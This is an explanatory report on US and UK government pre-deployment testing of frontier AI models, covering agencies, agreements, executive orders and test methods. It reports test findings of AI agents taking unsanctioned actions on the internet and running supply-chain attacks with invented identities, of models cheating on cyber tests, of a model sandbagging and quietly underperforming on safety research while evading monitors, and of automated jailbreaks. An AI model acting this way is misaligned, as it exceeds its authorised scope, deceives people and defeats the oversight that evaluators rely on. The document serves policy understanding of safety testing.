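# Government Testing of AI Models Before Release and the Voluntary Mitigations That Follow

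## What government testing before release is and who carries it out

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines an AI model before the developer releases it. The two government bodies that lead this work are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither can require a developer to take part.

A developer first gives the testers access to a model that the public cannot yet use. The testers ask it to do tasks that matter for security, such as breaking into a computer network, or try to make it help with something it should refuse. They report their findings, meaning any results that bear on risk, to the developer, and may also report them to national security officials in their own government. The developer may then make a change to reduce the risk, known as a mitigation, such as blocking a class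 of requests or limiting who can use the model at first. After that, the developer releases the model or holds it back. In practice, a mitigation can lead to another round of testing before release, and testing often continues afterward.

The case for involving governments is that companies know things about their models that officials don't. IFP, a think tank in Washington, argues that competition keeps much of the knowledge about advanced AI secret, and that policymakers get only infrequent, "sanitized" briefings. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the British institute, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

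### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, so the term applies to newer models as the technology improves. One example is Mythos, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, but it let UK AISI test the model. UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

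A safeguard is a measure that stops or detects harmful use or behaviour of a model. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. They may also monitor use or add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The New York Times described four UK AISI experts working on one in the spring of 2026. They asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works across a whole class of harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't need to find a new trick for each question.

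A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release, and one of the few places where the public can see what a government tester found. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the cards for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or the developers may not have included what it found.

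### What a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold

The anthrax exercise tested whether the model's safeguards would hold against someone determined to get round them. A capability test measures what the model can do without those safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these as separate research questions, one about how much AI systems can assist with cyberattacks and another about how well current safety features prevent misuse. In one capability test, AISI used a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly.

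Each kind of test needs a different version of the model. Refusals interfere with a capability test, because a model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, as described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A safeguard test needs a model with the protections that the public version will have.

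Both kinds of test are better at showing that a problem exists than at showing that there is none. A working jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a gap, but a week without one may mean either that the safeguards are good or that the testers ran out of ideas. Low capability scores are just as hard to interpret. IFP points out that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software and tools around a model, so testers have to experiment to find the set-up in which it performs best. They must then read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed.

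The results also call for different responses. A developer can try to close a jailbreak by retraining the model or adding a classifier. UK AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and shared the results with OpenAI, as it does with other companies. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times. A dangerous capability is usually harder to remove, so the developer is more likely to build stronger safeguards around it or, as Anthropic did with Mythos, restrict who gets the model.

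UK AISI also studies whether models detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. If they do, both kinds of results become less reliable.

### CAISI

CAISI sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. A 2023 executive order under President Joe Biden established it as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A month earlier, President Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", which has caused some confusion, according to Giella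 (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

Lutnick's renaming came with a new mission. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, including for backdoors (hidden ways of controlling or entering a system), and to coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The 2026 name change seems not to have altered these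 duties. The current list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

One of those duties is to represent US interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is in tension with the others because it makes CAISI an advocate for the industry whose products it examines. Pre-deployment testing is only part of CAISI's work. In a March update, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: adoption of AI across the US economy, an international environment that favours US AI, competition with China, secure deployment of US AI, and protection of US AI from adversaries.

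The centre has lacked steady leadership. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some critics fear that the move will politicise the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

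### UK AISI

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Sunak announced it in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, after a meeting that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The new name came with a focus on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*.

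The institute's research is still broader than that list, and includes alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended), control (how people can oversee systems that do not) and the influence of AI on people's views. The institute has close ties to the security services. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. By late November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

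The British body is much larger than CAISI. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the UK government (2025) described its testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. Transformer put its staff at more than three times CAISI's and its funding at almost six times, while ABC News put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one. The funding ratios differ mainly because the ABC News figure counts only the $10 million that Congress appropriated for CAISI for 2026. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, and this year's half brings its total to about $15 million. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it.

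The two bodies share research and testing under a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what each side intends to do. NIST lists one joint pre-deployment exercise from when both were still called "safety" institutes, and another joint project since CAISI was renamed in 2025.

### How the agreements came about

American testing grew out of promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, under Biden. They agreed to promote the "safe, secure, and transparent development" of their models. According to ABC News, they would share details with the new Commerce Department body and follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

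The US institute signed the first formal agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not require the results to be public and did not cover other frontier developers. Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but the institute and its two agreements remained in place.

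On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, a policy programme from July 2025. These were the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which a spokesperson told Axios were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* wrongly described the renegotiated deals as those with the three new companies. Later in May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

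On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It asks developers to let the government examine models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

### The two meanings of "voluntary"

All of these arrangements are voluntary. A developer may decline the test, or accept it and then decline to make a change that a finding suggests.

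Developers decide whether the government can test their models before release. Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to get a license, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do not take part. Britain is in the same position, since UK AISI has no regulatory power and depends on companies for access. If a developer declines, officials can test only the public version, after its release.

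Developers also choose whether to act on what the tests find. NIST speaks of "voluntary product improvements", and the AI Security Institute says that its access lets it "support" companies' safety-related decisions, which leaves the decisions with the companies. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. In car safety, by contrast, the US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. If an AI developer takes the test and then refuses a change, officials know about the risk, but the testing arrangement gives them no power to stop the release.

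A developer's good record of giving access is therefore poor evidence that it acts on the results. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations measures access and doesn't show how many of those tests led a developer to change anything. Governments do have powers outside the testing agreements. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI played only a peripheral part in that decision, according to Transformer.

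## What developers hand over and what the government tests

Because testing is voluntary, the developer and the testers have to agree on which version of the model the testers get, what they can see of its workings, and where and for how long they can run it. These terms determine much of what the testers can find.

### How a test begins

The developer has to make contact, since outsiders often don't know that a model exists until its developer tells them. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements gives no timetable for this, although under Executive Order 14409 the government asks for up to 30 days with some models. The time before release can be short. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its own safety policy. It released the model, its most capable at the time, a few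 weeks later, on 3 September.

Testers may get several versions of the same model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio, a private nonprofit that studies biological risks, received four: a pre-release version for measuring capability, a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals, and two set-ups with safeguards on. Government testers need a similar range. UK AISI ran one of its Astra tests with the cyber classifiers off to see what the model would attempt without them.

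One of OpenAI's own tests, 60 questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, shows how much the version matters. Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability is somewhere between 63% and 90%.

Testers also ask for information that ordinary users never see. The most useful is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. UK AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, could read it for two of its three days of testing. Apollo could not read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for part of its comparison. For safeguard tests, OpenAI gave four private companies an interface that showed which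 stage of its defences had blocked a request, whereas an outside attacker would see only the refusal.

Access doesn't always work as planned. UK AISI wanted to monitor its cyber tests by reading the summaries of Astra's reasoning that OpenAI provides to users. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing.

### Where the tests run

The American agreements allow CAISI to test in classified environments, according to NIST, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. This presumably lets officials use secret knowledge of weapons or software flaws without sharing it with the company.

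UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute has often tested models with open internet access and some safety filters off, because it thought testers would not learn what a model can do if they restricted it. This practice led to an incident in late July 2026. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, covers 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. In 19 cases, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attack. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no real harm. On 1 October, it published an update on its new security measures and the remaining work.

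Because of the incident, the institute cut all real systems out of its main test of Astra's conduct. It used other AI models to simulate the network, the websites and the people.

### What is public about the terms

NIST's release of 5 May summarises the agreements but doesn't include their text. It mentions that developers and officials share information, but doesn't specify how long CAISI may keep a model, how it must protect the copy, which results are confidential or whether a developer can object to publication.

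Retention matters because someone may discover a new kind of jailbreak a month after a test ends. Testers can check what it would unlock if they still have the helpful-only version; otherwise they must work with the public model. NIST also doesn't explain what it counts as one evaluation, so its total of more than 40 could include both a few days on a single topic and several weeks on many.

The White House has been no more open about its own rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it had still not published the framework by September.

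The Trump administration had also asked American developers not to give new models to UK AISI before release, but had dropped the request by October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). British access therefore depends on the goodwill of both the US government and the companies.

By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. Detailed public accounts of tests therefore come mainly from Britain.

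### What the tests measure

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers areas including cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

In the simpler cyber tests, a model must find a "flag", a hidden string of text, by taking a program apart or exploiting a flaw in it. The harder ones use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must link many steps into a complete attack. Testers record how many steps the model completes, how often it finishes the attack and what each attempt costs. Results are worrying when the model can do without help what used to take a skilled team. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it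 can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that Astra met this threshold after the model, among other things, built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

Cyber scores can mislead because models cheat. UK AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all of them had tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A flag that a model got by breaking the rules is weak evidence of whether it could solve the intended problem, though it is useful evidence about the model's conduct.

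Biological and chemical tests mostly compare the model with human experts. Testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon would be unethical, so testers use substitute tasks, such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI gave Astra 322 virology problems from SecureBio. Astra scored 56%, while a strong expert, at the 80th percentile, scores about 31%. On another set, about mistakes in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41% and a strong expert 54%. OpenAI placed Astra at the lower of two levels of concern, which covers models that can give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. The higher level covers models that can help an expert create a new threat. All such tests are limited because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

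In safeguard tests, what each jailbreak gives the attacker matters more than how many succeed. OpenAI grades jailbreaks by how many kinds of prohibited request they unlock and by how much of the model's ability survives, since some make the model worse at the task. The worst outcome is a universal jailbreak that takes little effort and leaves the model's ability intact. UK AISI can search for such jailbreaks automatically, and in February 2026 it published a technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

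Tests of a model's own conduct examine what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For instance, UK AISI has placed models in a simulated AI company to see whether they sabotage safety research. The worrying results in these tests are actions the user didn't authorise and signs that the model can hide its reasoning from the people or programs monitoring it.

### GPT-6 Astra before release

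UK AISI's main finding about Astra came from a new conduct test. It modelled the test on recent incidents in which AI agents had carried out supply-chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that the target relies on. Each run put Astra in a difficult simulated cybersecurity exercise where earlier attempts had failed. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. The exercise had its own legitimate target, so attacking anyone on the internet went beyond the task.

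Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%), which included repeated attempts at the same challenges. In some runs, the model invented identities to deceive developers, or made useful contributions to an open-source project to gain enough trust to get malicious code accepted. When UK AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 runs.

It is encouraging that a clearer instruction removed almost all of the behaviour, but users often give vague ones. In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning covered the scope of the task every time, so the behaviour was not simply a failure to notice the limits. Astra often tried to request the user's permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%).

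The main doubt about the finding is whether Astra believed the scenario was real. In its reasoning, it often considered that it might be in a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The 12% is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nobody can get hurt. UK AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. It also pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting beyond their task.

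The institute found no cases where the model sabotaged AI safety research without being prompted to, and very few where it refused to help with such research.

In a separate group of tests, UK AISI examined how easily people could monitor Astra. It measured the difficulty, expressed as a length of time, of competition mathematics problems that the model could solve half the time without writing down any reasoning. The result was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities would help a model evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. UK AISI did not test whether Astra could evade such a monitor, and it ran out of time to test the model on longer tasks.

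### What came out after release

On 28 September, 25 days after the release, UK AISI published a fuller account of the supply-chain test, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It showed that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, a comparison that OpenAI's summary of the test did not include.

UK AISI's comparison supports a less favourable picture of Astra than the one OpenAI gave the public at launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI's evidence included a test that placed a vulnerable but off-limits service next to extremely hard hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55% of runs, and Astra never attacked it. Both sets of results may be right, because a model can learn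 to leave a nearby server alone and still misbehave when tempted by an open-source project on the internet.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, took that figure from the September report. It is more than twice the 12% in the system card. Different scenarios or a different definition of an attack could produce such a gap, so it does not show that Astra's behaviour got worse during the month. The rate is not a fixed property of the model, since a small change to the instructions had already moved it from 12% to 0.4%.

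UK AISI's most striking capability result came on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release. Its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network. UK AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026), in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, explained that the network had gone through a security design review and that nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

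This was a large improvement in a short time. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's earlier 32-step range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

The conditions on Zero Energy favoured the models in three ways. UK AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team watched the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. Because the safeguards were off, the result can't be used to estimate what a criminal could do with the public version. The lack of defenders is harder to discount, since an intruder who never has to hide can try things that would set off alarms in a real company. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest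 run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, so an attacker who got past the safeguards could afford many failed attempts.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Time is the most obvious limit on testing. UK AISI told OpenAI that limited testing time had made its work on monitoring less thorough. Computing power can matter as much as time. The institute has found that a model appears more or less capable in a test when the usual cap on its computing power is raised.

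The model may also change after the test. Developers often share an early or nearly final version, and UK AISI has published tests of a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A model's uses may change too, even if the model stays the same. On 29 September OpenAI added a section about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. A test of Astra on a single task may not show how it behaves when it runs continuously.

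A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

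Astra did this only because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment showed only that it was able to. Two months after release, there was evidence of something closer to a habit. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI had found Astra quietly underperforming on safety research tasks, including attempts to find weaknesses in AI systems, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. UK AISI's clean result on research sabotage had not revealed this. The two tests may have looked for different things, and a clean result covers only the behaviour that the testers thought to look for.

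Models that recognise a test create a similar problem. In about half of Apollo's runs at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Apollo regarded the low rates of misbehaviour it found as poor evidence of whether the model tends to misbehave.

Even with an honest model and unlimited access, a finite number of test runs can't rule out rare failures. Suppose testers run a model *n* times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

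OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and got no flags at the highest level of severity. Under the rule, the upper bound on the rate of severe cases is about 0.0055%, or one task in 18,000. Over ten million similar tasks, that would allow around 550 severe cases. The bound assumes that the automated monitor catches every severe case. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles.

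A dozen runs can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, even though tens of thousands can't establish that it will never misuse that ability. The same arithmetic in reverse puts GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy at 78% or higher, with 95% confidence, because it won all 12 of its runs.

The rule of three breaks down for jailbreaks because it assumes that every trial is independent and carries the same risk. Even if those assumptions held, 300 clean trials couldn't rule out a 1% chance of success per attempt, and at that rate an attacker who makes 300 attempts will get through about 95% of the time. Real attackers do better because they study each refusal, change the prompt and concentrate on whatever seems to be weakening the model. Once they find a jailbreak that works, they can reuse and share it, so the failure rate for that prompt may jump from near zero to near 100%,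 which an average over the testers' earlier prompts can't predict.

In the tests of Astra's safeguards, the four private companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which defences were blocking them. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them. That search had access to the model's reasoning and to OpenAI's internal safeguard rules, and one part of the wider automated effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The private companies' result therefore depended partly on how hard they were able to look. Testers who report finding nothing should also report the hours and computing power they used and the access they had.

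## How findings reach national security officials

CAISI's testers work in a civilian agency, while the officials who defend government networks or track weapons programmes work elsewhere. Until June 2026, the main link between them was a taskforce that CAISI chairs. Executive Order 14409 then set up another route, through the National Security Agency (NSA), for models with strong hacking abilities. The NSA is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

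### The TRAINS Taskforce

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce dates from November 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
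- the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. NIST listed only six in a March presentation, counting CAISI and the NSA separately. Either the taskforce grew quickly that spring, or the larger figure includes agencies within the same department.

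CAISI needs these agencies because answering many of the questions requires secret knowledge. The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. To judge how dangerous a model's answer about nuclear material is, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which facts are already public, and people in the Energy Department's laboratories are more likely to know. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten participating laboratories, described the work as evaluating models before developers deploy them (PNNL, 2024).

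Member agencies may learn about a finding through their own experts, who can take part in tests because the members lend each other staff and equipment and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. CAISI may also send them the results. One of the taskforce's three stated goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space".

That phrase allows for very different uses. CISA might warn hospitals and water companies about a new kind of attack. The NSA, which breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, might want to use the same kind of attack. NIST's summary of CAISI's agreements with developers is narrower. It describes confidential sharing of results to improve safeguards and testing methods, and doesn't mention other agencies' missions. Because the agreements are not public, outsiders can't tell whether a developer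 may limit who sees its results.

NIST has not publicly described the taskforce as having any power over a release. Its members can prepare their own defences, give CAISI feedback on its tests or warn their superiors. The Department of Commerce said in 2025 that CAISI would also work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which does have legal power, through its control of exports. The bureau issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026.

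### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of testing new models. They must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the document doesn't mention CAISI.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Under Section 3(a) of the order, the agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't otherwise define. Because the tasks are secret, developers can't train models on them, but outside researchers also can't check whether the tasks measure the right thing or whether the threshold is sensible.

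**The NSA director's decision.** The order then leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, but readers disagree about what this refers to. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes it to mean the final decision on whether a particular model exceeds the threshold. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, read it as a power to decide when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers. The wording fits setting the threshold at least as well. The difference may be small in practice, since an official who controls the test and the threshold will largely control which models exceed it.

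The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this gives the decision to the head of an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but need not consult the Commerce Department.

The NSA can't test a model before release unless the developer hands it over, so a company that stays out of the scheme avoids the benchmark when the result would be most useful. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers can't opt out of this part of the order, because the NSA has to run its benchmark whether or not they volunteer, but that is true only of models already on the market.

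Under Section 3(b), which is voluntary, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". A May draft of the order had set the period at 90 days.

The shorter period matters because testers already run out of time, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers a week still complies. But the period ends when the partners get the model, not when the public does. If the partners then use it for a month, officials might have two months before general release, provided that they keep their access. The order does not specify whether they do.

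Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. These conditions matter to developers, and to the public if the model is dangerous. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

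**Joint selection of trusted partners.** Developers can also work with the government to choose which organisations get a covered model early. Early access is meant to let defenders, such as banks and electricity companies, use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

A place on the list also has commercial value, so the method of selection matters. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, states in its *Complaint* (2026) that the authorities did not disclose which partners regained Mythos 5 in June or the criteria for selecting them. The group also argues that independent and open-source programmers seem unable to become partners. Excluding them would be unfair, and it would also be a practical weakness because companies and governments depend on code they maintain.

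Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing a model. This doesn't limit what officials can do under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department turned to export controls.

The agencies that receive findings under the order are also potential customers for the models. On 5 June Trump signed a related memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that agency staff can widely use the best frontier models. A high score on a hacking test can therefore make the government want a model even though the score is also a reason to restrict it.

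### The vulnerability clearinghouse

A cyber test can also reveal flaws in other people's software. If a model breaks into a computer through a previously unknown weakness in a browser, someone has to fix the browser regardless of what happens to the model.

Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for such flaws, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. It is meant to prevent duplicate scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and get patches to the people who need them. The White House (2026) launched it as GOLD EAGLE. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the launch to 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) run it together with industry.

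At the launch, the White House said GOLD EAGLE had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. It gave no figures and named no participating companies, so the scheme is hard to assess. Funding is also uncertain, as the White House is relying on existing resources and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

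The legal basis for this information sharing is also weak. According to Protect Democracy, it depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. A senior official acknowledged at the launch that without renewal of the act, "this effort is fundamentally challenged." When Protect Democracy filed its complaint on 1 September, the protections were due to expire at the end of that month. The Senate had voted to extend them to 11 December, but the House had passed a bill without the extension.

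The order also leaves a conflict of interest unresolved. The Treasury must consult the NSA about the clearinghouse, and the NSA has uses for unpatched flaws. Section 2(d) has no rule on whether the agency may ask for a repair to be delayed.

### The framework that only companies have seen

The agencies had until 1 August to turn Section 3(b) into a working arrangement with developers. On 3 August a White House official announced that they had met the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Rozen (2026) reported in Reuters' *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure models or report the results.

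Some developers knew more about the tests. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about them on 4 August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the week before to discuss the tests and his company's upcoming models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details, leaving other companies, researchers and US allies to guess.

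In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings said that a covered frontier model under the framework must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They said the framework had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art".

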